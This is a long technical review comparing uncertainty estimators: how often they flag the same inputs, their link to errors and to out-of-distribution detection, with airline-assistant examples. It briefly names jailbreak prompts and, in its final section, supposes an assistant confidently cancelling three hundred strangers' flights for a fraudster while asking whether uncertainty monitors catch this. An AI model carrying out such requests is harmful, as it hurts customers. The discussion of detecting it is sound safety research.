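One view is that difficulty lies in the input. A blurred photograph or an ambiguous question is hard for any model, so any reasonable estimator should give it a high uncertainty score. A more general argument is that a perfect estimator would rank cases by their probability of error. Two perfect estimators would produce the same ranking, so estimators should agree more as they improve.

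The other view is that estimators use different evidence. Token probabilities, the spread of sampled answers and a model's activations can each contain information that the others lack. Similarly, two well-calibrated doctors may worry about different patients if one uses X-rays and the other uses blood tests. The argument about perfect estimators assumes that they all have the same information, so it doesn't apply here. If this view is right, choosing an estimator means choosing which errors to catch, even when all the candidates have the same AUROC.

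### Hard skin lesions and hard-to-grade answers

Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) argue for the first view in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*. They trained classifiers to separate malignant skin lesions from others, using images from 18 sources, and compared five estimators on 5,920 test images: a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, DropConnect, Flipout and DUQ. DropConnect works like dropout but switches off random weights instead of random units. Flipout draws weights from learned distributions. DUQ needs only one pass and measures how close an image's features are to a learned centre for each class.

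The rank correlations between the methods' entropy scores ranged from 0.54 (DropConnect and Flipout) to 0.91 (DUQ and the deep ensemble). Flipout's training was unstable and its accuracy was lower, so the 0.54 may reflect a poor training run. Without Flipout, the lowest correlation is 0.68. The methods ranked the inputs similarly even though their calibration clearly differed. The expected calibration error was 0.013 for the ensemble and 0.057 for DropConnect.

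The shared ordering also helped to find errors. Deferring the 20% of images with the highest ensemble uncertainty reduced the error rate from 7.4% on all images to 2.5% on the rest, so the deferred images contained about 73% of the errors. As a further check, Koole and colleagues tested the methods on 3,289 images that they had kept out of training because the archive listed their diagnosis as indeterminate. All five methods gave these images higher average entropy than the ordinary test images, even though the indeterminate labels did not come from any model.

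However, the five methods use the same pretrained network design, training images and summary statistic. One hospital's photographs had a white background where other sources had black, and every method gave them the highest average entropy of any source. Replacing the white with black in 16 of these images lowered the entropy under all five methods. The images had high entropy partly because they differed from the rest of the training data, so a network trained differently might have given them low entropy. Agreement among the five methods therefore doesn't show whether an image is hard in general or only for these networks.

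In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that closely related uncertainty scores agree strongly for language models. They had 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade students' answers to 14 questions. Each model graded every answer five times, and they computed 14 uncertainty scores from the repeats. Four of the scores use only the grades, and the other ten compare the models' written reasons. The four grade-based scores correlated strongly with one another, and so did reason-based scores that used the same measure of similarity. These patterns held across models, questions and prompts.

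Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because scores within a family summarise the same five outputs. It is more surprising that they can still disagree on order. Suppose five gradings of one essay split three to two between two grades, and five gradings of another split three, one and one:

| Score | Essay with a 3–2 split | Essay with a 3–1–1 split |
|---|---|---|
| Share that differ from the most common grade | 0.40 | 0.40 |
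| Entropy of the grades | 0.97 bits | 1.37 bits |
| 1 minus the gap between the two most common grades | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A teacher with time to recheck one essay would pick the second using entropy and the first using the gap. The two essays tie on the simplest score. Li and colleagues tested all three scores, and entropy had the best average rank at finding wrong grades.

### From correlation to shared flags

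A reviewer sees only the top of the ranking, so the airline needs to know what a correlation implies there. As an illustration, suppose that two scores are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and together they form an elliptical cloud. The correlation between them then determines how many flags they share:

| Correlation | Flag overlap at a 10% review rate | Kappa at a 10% review rate | Flag overlap at a 1% review rate |
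|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 56% | 0.51 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.25 | 13% |
| 0.135 | 15% | 0.05 | 2% |
| 0 (chance) | 10% | 0 | 1% |

On this assumption, the skin-lesion correlations of 0.54 and 0.91 correspond to top tenths that overlap by about 35% and 70%. Koole and colleagues conclude that a method that needs little compute, such as DUQ, recovers almost the same ordering as the ensemble. A correlation of 0.91 supports that, but about 30 of every 100 patients flagged by one method could still go unflagged by the other. Overlap also shrinks as flags become rarer, which matters for a system that escalates only one request in a hundred.

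Real scores are seldom jointly normal, and in general a correlation doesn't determine the overlap. Suppose two estimators order 1,000 requests identically, except that the first hundred on each list are the second hundred on the other. Their rank correlation is 0.988, yet at a 10% review rate they flag none of the same requests. Now suppose they agree exactly on the top hundred and order the other 900 independently at random. The overlap is 100%, but the rank correlation is only about 0.27. Studies that report only correlations therefore don't show how many cases both estimators would send to a reviewer.

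### Counting the shared flags

Few studies seem to count how many of the same inputs different estimators flag at a fixed review rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler, 2026) does, but for small networks that classify genetic data. The closest figures for language models are the top-tenth comparisons in Lin's study of depression ratings, which scored severity rather than uncertainty. Neither study covers a frontier model.

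Saran and colleagues compared deep ensembles of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution for every weight. They trained all three to similar accuracy and used the standard deviation of the predictions as the uncertainty score. For each pair of methods, they then counted how many of the 100 most uncertain samples in each class were the same. Two of the tasks were to predict which proteins bind to a stretch of RNA or DNA.

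| Task | Shared among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Real RNA sequences | 69–88 |
| Simulated DNA, correct labels | 71–80 |
| Simulated DNA, two proteins with half their training labels swapped | 42–58 |

These figures look high partly because the test sets were small. The simulated data had about 300 test sequences per protein, so if the top 100 came from each protein's own sequences, unrelated methods would share about 33 of them by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be about 0.57–0.70 with correct labels and 0.13–0.37 for the two mislabelled proteins. For the RNA task, unrelated methods would share about half of the top 100 by chance.

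The drop after mislabelling is only partial evidence against the first view. All three methods became most uncertain about the two mislabelled proteins, so they agreed on where the problem was. Swapping half the labels meant they no longer distinguished the two proteins, so most of the proteins' sequences became about equally uncertain and there was little difference left to rank them by.

Sampling noise also causes some of the disagreement. On the RNA data, Saran and colleagues compared the ranking from 5 dropout passes with the ranking from all 100. Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings order pairs of cases, was 0.78, even though the 5 passes were among the 100. For Bayesian networks it was 0.81. Between different methods, the median tau was 0.51–0.78 on the DNA task and the simpler RNA tasks. A ranking from a few samples may therefore match the same estimator's ranking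 from many samples no better than it matches a different method's ranking.

A third task gives much stronger support to the second view. The same three methods classified bone-marrow cells into four types, and all were right about 99% of the time. Yet dropout's uncertainty ranking was almost unrelated to the Bayesian network's (tau 0.12) and slightly opposed to the ensemble's (−0.12). Converting the paper's percentages into counts shows what a reviewer would find in each method's most uncertain tenth:

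| Method | Errors among 3,600 cells | Errors among the 360 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural network | About 43 | About 40 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | About 36 | About 22 |
| Deep ensemble | About 40 | About 2 |

Reviewing the cells the ensemble flagged would have found fewer errors than reviewing 360 random cells, which would contain about four. One cell type made up 93% of the ensemble's flags. The ensemble's members classified many cells correctly but with different degrees of confidence, and the standard deviation counted this as uncertainty. Saran and colleagues blame the use of standard deviation as the score, but mutual information ranked the samples almost identically, so switching to it would probably not have helped. The classifier had only two layers of ten units each, so this result doesn't establish how ensembles perform in general, but it shows that equally accurate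 estimators aren't necessarily interchangeable.

### What 46 estimators have in common

Estimators have more room to disagree on language models than on these classifiers, because language models provide more kinds of evidence. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 estimators on 12 combinations of model and task. The three models were Mistral-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The four tasks were staying faithful to a supplied document, answering short factual questions, writing long factual answers, and declining to describe things that don't exist.

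For the seven estimators with the best average AUROC, the researchers computed rank correlations between the scores given to the same responses. Three of them correlated with one another at 0.78 or more. The first is the probability of the whole answer. The second, Claim-Conditioned Probability, adjusts token probabilities according to whether alternative words would change the claim. The third, CocoaMSP, combines the answer's probability with the differences in meaning among sampled answers. All three start from token probabilities, and the adjustments in the last two change the ranking of responses only moderately. An airline that already has the token probabilities should check whether sampling more answers would help it find enough extra errors to justify the cost.

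The other four scores, including SentenceSAR, which also uses token probabilities, correlated less strongly with the first three. A score that measures how much sampled answers contradict one another had weak correlations with all the others. AttentionScore, which uses the model's attention weights, had a correlation of 0.61 with the seventh score, the number of tokens in the response.

When Llama 2 13B worked from supplied documents, a response's token count predicted unsupported statements better (AUROC 0.75) than the best uncertainty estimator, AttentionScore (0.69). The share of responses with unsupported statements rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Among responses of similar length, token count did little better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.54–0.57. Flagging by token count would therefore mostly send reviewers long responses, while another estimator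 might pick out doubtful short ones.

Agnimo and colleagues also tested whether the estimators that work best on one task also work best on others. With the model held fixed, Kendall's tau between the performance rankings for different tasks averaged only 0.09–0.13. With the task held fixed, tau between models was 0.71 for long answers and 0.66 for short questions, though only 0.34 for supplied documents and 0.30 for things that don't exist. These figures don't directly measure whether estimators flag the same responses. If all the estimators found the same hard inputs, as the first view holds, they would perform about equally well and their ranking would be luck. That could explain the low agreement between tasks, but not the high agreement between models on long answers and short questions. At least on those two tasks, some estimators really were better than others, and the advantage didn't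 carry over to different tasks.

The models in this study are old because the researchers relied on existing human annotations of their outputs. Newer models show some of the same dependence on the setting. In the grading benchmark, the estimators' rankings varied most from one question to another. On two public datasets, scores based on the grades alone worked better for StableLM 2 1.6B, the weakest grader, while scores that compared written reasons worked better for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest. Li and colleagues found that Gemini's reasons were more coherent, which made comparing them more useful.

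Estimators can respond differently even when they receive the same candidate outputs. Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, using programs that convert sentences into graphs of their meaning. When they raised the number of candidate graphs per sentence from three to ten, only a score based on shared wording consistently got better at finding poor graphs.

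### When stated confidence and token probability disagree

Stated confidence and token probability often differ a lot in scale, even when they come from the same model and concern the same answer. This suggests that difficulty alone doesn't determine the scores. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the two on MMLU-Pro for five main models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 16–29% of the questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25–60 points above their token probabilities. On easier benchmarks, the calibration errors of the two signals were usually closer, and sometimes stated confidence had the smaller error. Separate thresholds could correct for the gap if it were the same on every question, but these averages don't show whether it was.

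"Token probability" can refer to the raw probability of the chosen answer letter, or to that probability divided by the total for all the valid letters. In one test of Mistral-7B, the choice between these scores changed the calibration error from 0.891 to 0.066. It can also change which of two questions looks less certain. Suppose the model gives the chosen letter 0.30 on one question and the other valid letters 0.02 in total, with the rest going to words that aren't valid answers. On a second question, it gives the chosen letter 0.60 and the others 0.40. The first question looks less certain by the raw score (0.30 against 0.60), but the second looks less certain after division (0.94 against 0.60).

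In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured whether the two signals rise and fall together. They had 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answer questions from eight classification tasks and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They also recorded the probability of each chosen answer, divided by the total probability of the valid options.

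Stated confidence and token probability had a correlation of 0.48 when each was averaged over whole combinations of model, task and prompt, but an average correlation of only 0.135 across individual questions within a combination. So a model that states high confidence on a task may also have high token probabilities there, but its stated confidence on a particular question is a poor guide to the token probability of that answer. If the scores within a combination were jointly normal, about 15% of the questions in the top tenth on one score would also be in the top tenth on the other, compared with 10% by chance.

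Stated ratings are often very coarse, so the low correlation doesn't prove that the two signals contain contradictory evidence. Many of the smaller base models, which had no instruction training, gave ratings mostly around 8 or 10. The airline would have to break ties at random, which lowers the overlap with any other estimator. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel that preserves some information about the order, and more when the ratings are well spread. Token probabilities can lose detail too, since those of larger instruction-trained models often crowd near 1. The correlation may be higher for frontier models that use the whole scale, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

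Sometimes an estimator produces no score to compare. With one wording of the task, Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a numerical confidence from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's responses on SST-2, a set of short texts labelled positive or negative. A system would then flag almost none of the responses or almost all of them, depending on whether it treats a missing score as low or high uncertainty.

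### Confident misconceptions

Estimators can also agree by missing the same errors. For each of their five methods, Koole and colleagues grouped the images by how many of the other four had misclassified them. Average entropy rose with the number of wrong methods but dipped for images that all four got wrong, where overconfidence peaked. Some of these errors may have been caused by a marker that clinicians place beside a lesion to measure it. Almost all the non-malignant images with very low entropy contained one, so the networks may have learned to treat it as a sign that the lesion is harmless. The researchers noticed this pattern by inspection and didn't measure it, but it illustrates how a misleading feature can make several networks confidently wrong about the same image.

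Language models do something similar with popular misconceptions. Suppose a customer of the airline has to visit an embassy in Australia's capital and asks which city to fly to. The assistant answers Sydney instead of Canberra because it learned from its training text to associate Sydney with the capital. Ten sampled answers all mean Sydney, so the semantic entropy is zero, and sampling another hundred would give the same result. The token probability is high because of the same learned association, and the stated confidence may be high too. Each of these scores measures how strongly the model favours its answer, so all three can miss an error that the model makes consistently.

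A probe can separate right from wrong answers in such cases because people supply labels that show which answers are which. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Confidence Manifold* with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.80–0.97. For four of the models, the researchers also tested scores based on the models' outputs. Semantic entropy reached only 0.55–0.60. The results for Qwen2-7B were:

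| Score | AUROC on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.64 |
| Probe | 0.94 |

The figure for semantic entropy is far below the average of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues found on more ordinary questions. The mix of errors can explain such a difference, because AUROC is an average over the wrong answers and each kind of error counts in proportion to its share. Suppose semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.9 for errors that vary from sample to sample, and 0.5 for repeated misconceptions, which receive the same scores as right answers. If misconceptions make up 10% of the errors, the overall AUROC is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86. If they make up 80%, the overall AUROC of the same estimator is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

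This also explains why the advantage of probes disappeared on other questions. On two sets of science and common-sense questions and one of factual claims, P(True) reached 0.93–0.95 for Qwen2-7B. A simple probe that compares activations with the averages for right and wrong answers reached 0.91–0.97. Output-based and activation-based estimators can both do well where errors usually come with visible doubt, but they differ on errors the model makes confidently.

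A model's activations can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one even when its outputs favour the wrong one. One possible reason is that the training text contains both the misconception and corrections of it, and the model has learned something from each. Cho and colleagues found some evidence that this information affects behaviour. When they pushed Qwen2-7B's activations along the direction the probe had learned, its error rate on held-out questions fell from 56% to 52%, and pushing the opposite way raised it to 61%. Random directions had almost no effect. Roy and colleagues corrected no wrong answers with a similar intervention, so the effect may depend on the model, the task or how the direction is found.

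The comparison on TruthfulQA probably exaggerates the practical advantage of probes. The researchers supplied right and wrong answers and read the activations as the model processed them, whereas an airline would need to score answers that its assistant writes. Supplying the answers also favours probes, because a probe scores one particular answer, while semantic entropy measures the spread of a model's answers to a question. By itself, semantic entropy therefore gives the same score to a right and a wrong answer supplied for the same question.

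Even among probes, the training questions affect which answers get flagged. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39–0.66 on the three other question sets. Training on several datasets together raised this to 0.73–0.91 for instruction-trained models with at least 1 billion parameters. On HaluEval, which has a different format, the TruthfulQA probes scored 0.18–0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. An AUROC below 0.5 means that a right answer tends to get a higher risk score than a wrong one, so an airline that used such a probe on questions like HaluEval's would tend to send right answers for review ahead of wrong ones.

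## Is an unfamiliar input the same as a likely error?

A probe trained on TruthfulQA can rank HaluEval answers backwards, and its score doesn't show that the question format is new. An airline might want a second flag for unfamiliar requests, or it might hope that its existing uncertainty score already rises on them. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) describes it as a common assumption that out-of-distribution inputs lead to high epistemic uncertainty. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats finding errors and finding unfamiliar inputs as complementary parts of reliability, and proposes one classifier, SURE+, for both.

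Others argue that the two jobs need different estimators. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, set out the best possible score for each. For deciding when to abstain, it is the expected loss on that input. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, it is a ratio:

p_new(x) / p_familiar(x)

A density ratio compares how common an input is in a new source with how common it is in the familiar one. Suppose Portuguese messages make up 2% of the past requests to an airline's assistant and 40% of those from a new route. A Portuguese message then has a ratio of 20 based on language alone, regardless of how well the assistant answers in Portuguese.

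### Two cases that come apart

A familiar question can produce high uncertainty without an error. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) give the example of asking what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. Both "anagram" and "dyslexia" count as right. The wording is ordinary, but a model's sampled answers may split between the two, which raises semantic entropy.

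The opposite case is an unfamiliar input that the model handles well. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied mild corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell by 27%, but the network still classified more than half of the corrupted pictures correctly.

Suppose 100 of the airline's 1,000 requests are unfamiliar, and the assistant gets 30 of those wrong, along with 45 of the 900 familiar ones. A detector that flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar requests has an AUROC of 1 for unfamiliarity, but it catches only 30 of the 75 errors, and its AUROC for errors is 0.66. That is still better than chance because the assistant gets unfamiliar requests wrong six times as often as familiar ones. The larger this difference in error rates, the better one score can detect both unfamiliar inputs and errors. For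 example, a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" gets every picture of an aeroplane wrong, so all of those unfamiliar inputs are also errors.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Distance-based detectors ignore the model's answer and measure how unusual its activations are. The best-known version uses the Mahalanobis distance:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record the activations, usually at the last layer before the output.
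2. Fit a Gaussian to each class. This gives a mean μ_c for each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the activations spread in each direction.
3. For a new input with activations a, compute the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

D² = min over c of (a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose two activations are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input two units from the nearest mean along the first scores 4/4 = 1, while an input two units away along the second scores 4/0.25 = 16. A simpler alternative measures the distance to the nearest individual training examples.

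A picture that falls where the clusters of two dog breeds overlap can be close to both means and get a low distance score, even though the classifier gives the two breeds equal probability. A drawing of a dog may be far from every mean but still clearly on the right side of the class boundary.

### The 2024 disentanglement benchmark

Mucsányi and colleagues ran the largest early comparison of these jobs. They reimplemented 19 methods, including deep ensembles, dropout, Laplace, SWAG and Mahalanobis distance, and evaluated them on 13 tasks using ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. One method was too unstable to run on ImageNet, where the experiments used ResNet-50, a small network by current standards.

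Mucsányi and colleagues first tested whether splitting a method's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, as in the entropy decomposition, gives two different scores. Across the twelve methods that allowed such a split, the rank correlation between the two parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. An airline could hardly use such closely correlated scores to decide which customers need a clarifying question and which need an expert. Some correlation was unavoidable, because ambiguous pictures are also rarer in ImageNet's training data, but they put that part of the correlation at no more than 0.45.

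Mahalanobis distance behaved quite differently from the other methods on ImageNet:

| Task | Result for Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|
| Detecting corrupted images, severity two of five | Best of the 18 methods |
| The same, severity three | Behind ensembles |
| The same, severities four and five | Behind the plain classifier's own score |
| Telling right from wrong answers on normal images | Could not do it |
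| Predicting where human labellers disagree | No correlation |

The method's rank correlation with the plain classifier's score was only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues see this as promising, since one score could measure unfamiliarity and the other ambiguity. The first row of the table needs a caveat, because Mahalanobis distance was the only method they had fitted to detect corruptions of severity two. Stronger corruption made detection easier for every method but helped Mahalanobis least. DDU, a detector with a similar design, came last at severity two with an AUROC of 0.675, so measuring distance was not enough to do well.

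Some results support using one score to detect both unfamiliar inputs and likely errors. Mahalanobis distance became better at finding errors when corrupted images were mixed with normal ones, because the model was wrong more often on the corrupted images. Ordinary uncertainty scores also kept separating right from wrong answers on corrupted ImageNet images, even when accuracy fell below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 they got worse as accuracy fell. For nine of the 13 tasks, the rankings of methods on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

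### Tests against a known truth

Nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty of a photograph, so the 2024 benchmark used the detection of corrupted images as a stand-in. For *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), including Mucsányi, built data whose true epistemic uncertainty can be computed. They kept the inputs of 13 real data tables but generated the outcomes from random functions with known noise, so they could work out which functions remained plausible given a training sample.

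They define epistemic uncertainty as the extra loss the model should expect, on average over those plausible functions, compared with knowing the true one. With squared error, it has two parts:

epistemic uncertainty = variance of the plausible values + (prediction − their mean)²

Suppose a flight's expected delay is equally likely to be 20 or 40 minutes, so the mean is 30 and the variance is 100. A model that predicts 30 has an epistemic uncertainty of 100. Predicting 50 instead adds the squared distance from the mean, which is 400, for a total of 500. If every member of an ensemble predicts 50, their disagreement is zero, so it reflects neither the variance nor the added 400.

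Across 17 methods, the average rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Every method tracked the variance better than the full epistemic uncertainty, which includes bias, so the estimates captured the bias only partly. The two best methods, VLGP and SNGP-Het, are based on Gaussian processes, which typically become less certain far from the training data.

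Wizgall and colleagues also conclude that the entanglement is less severe than the 2024 benchmark suggested, at least when epistemic uncertainty means variance. True aleatoric uncertainty and the true variance had a correlation of 0.42 in their data, so accurate estimates should correlate too. The two parts of a deep ensemble's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.36, slightly below the true value. But the new data are tables with numerical outcomes, so they don't show that the ImageNet correlations were harmless.

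In another experiment, Wizgall and colleagues trained models on the chemistry of white wines and tested whether their epistemic scores could pick out red ones. They then repeated the test on red and white wines matched for Mahalanobis distance from the training data. The matched red wines still had unusual combinations of properties. The AUROCs were:

| Score | All wines | Matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
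| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| VLGP | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The matching was designed to make Mahalanobis distance useless, so its lower score is not informative. But VLGP and SNGP-Het, the most accurate estimators of epistemic uncertainty, also scored lower, and the deep ensemble became the best detector. The classifier trained on both colours scored high, which shows that the wines were still easy to tell apart. Both columns draw on the same set of red wines, but the best detector depends on which of them are selected.

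### Do the detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the broadest case against using one score for both unfamiliar inputs and likely errors. A classifier learns only what separates its own classes. The researchers trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so its activations for the two overlapped almost entirely, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance.

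Scores based on the classifier's output also have the opposite weakness of rising on familiar inputs. Many ordinary ImageNet pictures show several objects and could take several labels. When Li, Lu and colleagues used output-based scores to distinguish these from pictures of classes outside ImageNet, the AUROCs were only about 0.6.

In their view, epistemic uncertainty doesn't resolve this. With unlimited training data, only one setting of the weights would remain plausible, so epistemic uncertainty would vanish everywhere, even on unfamiliar inputs. In a small experiment with a Laplace approximation, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew. But real training sets are finite, and in the wine experiment ensemble disagreement still found some unfamiliar inputs that distance missed.

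Modelling the familiar data perfectly isn't enough to detect unfamiliar inputs well either. Li, Lu and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An input of −3 is very rare among familiar inputs but about 3,000 times rarer still among unfamiliar ones, so a good detector should let it pass. Flagging inputs by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 0.86, while flagging the highest values gives 0.92, the best possible. But choosing to flag only high values requires knowing where the unfamiliar inputs will be.

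Training a classifier with an extra class for "anything else" can help it recognise some unfamiliar inputs but not others. Li, Lu and colleagues used keyboards and porcupines as the normal classes and cups and skyscrapers as the extra one. Their classifier recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

The responses so far mostly accept the theoretical point but disagree about what follows from it. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) rejects out-of-distribution detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty, although it reports supplementary results on that test, in which its own ensemble did best. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) still uses the test to compare scores computed from the same model, but warns against treating any of these scores as a universally reliable detector.

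Paplhám and colleagues compared how well 14 methods find avoidable error with how well they detect unfamiliar images. They used images that many people had labelled, which let them estimate how much of a model's error on each image was avoidable. On CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels per image, the methods' ranking at finding avoidable error had a correlation of only 0.18 with their ranking at detecting similar but unfamiliar images, and 0.04 with their ranking at detecting very different ones. On a set of faces labelled by apparent age, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. The best method can therefore depend on the task, but it doesn't always.

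Ranking the methods by how well they decided when to abstain gave almost the same order as ranking them by avoidable error (correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H). Paplhám and colleagues attribute this to the data, since total error and avoidable error were high on mostly the same images. They also note that true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had a correlation of 0.87 on this dataset, so a high correlation between a method's two estimates doesn't necessarily mean the method has failed.

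Another approach is to stop using unfamiliarity as the target. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* defines a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, so a perfect monitor flags every input the model gets wrong. Replacing the model changes the scope even if the inputs stay the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies a related idea to aircraft. It checks separately whether the camera image is plausible, whether the output looks abnormal, and whether the network's activations contain the features its prediction normally relies on. An image can pass the first two checks and fail the third.

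### Ambiguous questions and language models

The same problem arises when language models answer questions, and two 2026 studies measured its effect. Both use the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if a score ranks answers for rejection no better than chance and 1 if it ranks them perfectly.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One version has a single right answer, one has several, and one leaves out information needed to answer it. They tested 16 uncertainty scores on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over the five models, the results included:

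| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 uncertainty scores got worse in the two harder settings, questions with several right answers and underspecified questions, but for opposite reasons. When a question has several right answers, the model can look too uncertain. If it is asked to name a desert animal and spreads its probability evenly over eight correct ones, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, even though all eight answers are correct. On underspecified questions, the models hardly ever asked for clarification. They picked one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than on ordinary questions they got wrong.

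To correct for ambiguity, Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a question is ambiguous and used its output to adjust six uncertainty scores for five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, the ratio for semantic entropy rose from 0.64 to 0.76. In one example, a question about the number of levels in Pac-Man has two accepted answers, 256 and 21, and the adjustment lowered the predicted risk of error from 74% to almost zero.

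Recognising ambiguity probably doesn't explain all of this gain. The predictor rated the Pac-Man question only slightly more likely to be ambiguous than one about the number of lines in a sonnet (0.53 against 0.44). Using the actual ambiguity labels instead of its predictions raised the semantic entropy result only to 0.67. For another score, the predictions raised the ratio from 0.20 to 0.57, while the labels left it at about 0.20. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that graded probabilities are more useful than yes-or-no labels. The predictor may also have picked up signs of error that have little to do with ambiguity.

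The two studies also count errors differently. Staliūnaitė and colleagues accept any of the valid answers to an ambiguous question, while Goloburda and colleagues mark every direct answer to an underspecified question as wrong. The airline has to decide for itself what counts as an error. For the customer with two bookings, changing either flight without asking is a mistake, so the request should be flagged as ambiguous. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes measuring ambiguity directly, from the different ways the request can be read, because the model's answers can hide or exaggerate it.

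### What counts as unfamiliar to a language model

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) develops a method for language models but tests its epistemic part on image classification, because it is unclear what would be out-of-distribution for a language model whose training data are vast and undisclosed. With an image classifier, researchers can leave dogs out of the training data and know that images of dogs are out-of-distribution.

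One way to get inputs that are unfamiliar to a model is to train a small one from scratch. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a corpus of simple machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, then adds one error to a chosen share of the words. Typing errors are new to that model, whereas a commercial assistant's training data contains millions of them. The paper also treats jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, as unfamiliar input. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) instead changes the form of the prompt, for example by using a longer passage or adding a distracting option to a multiple-choice question. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists changes in language, subject, task and word meaning.

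These definitions need different detectors. A message in a rare language may produce activations far from those of the airline's usual requests, so a distance score has a good chance of catching it. A request that combines familiar parts in a new way, such as a refund in loyalty points for a pet's seat on a partner airline, is more like the matched red wines, where the distance score failed and the ensemble did somewhat better.

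The airline can compare new requests with its own calibration cases instead of guessing what the developer's training data contained. It can use the kind of classifier that Lin and colleagues trained to reweight conformal calibration cases, because the classifier's output gives an estimate of the ratio in Paplhám and colleagues' analysis. But the classifier needs examples of the new requests first, so it can't protect the airline from the first few. Comparing inputs also can't flag a change of pet policy, because customers will ask about rabbits in the same words as before.

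## Does uncertainty reveal dangerous behaviour?

Fraudsters can also use the same words as honest customers. A request to cancel a stranger's booking may look like hundreds that the airline's assistant has handled correctly, so a check for unfamiliar inputs can miss it. An uncertainty score could still catch it if the assistant's uncertainty rises when it is about to do harm.

Some researchers expect uncertainty to reveal dangerous behaviour because developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A model that complies anyway may have come close to refusing, and its token probabilities or sampled answers could show this. Others hold that uncertainty measures doubt about an output, while danger depends on the consequences of acting on it. On this view, danger needs its own detector, and how far to trust that detector is a separate question.

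### Confident or uncertain, harmless or harmful

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A customer asks when check-in closes, and ten sampled answers give the same time | A fraudster asks for three hundred strangers' flights to be cancelled, and the assistant issues the same command in all ten samples |
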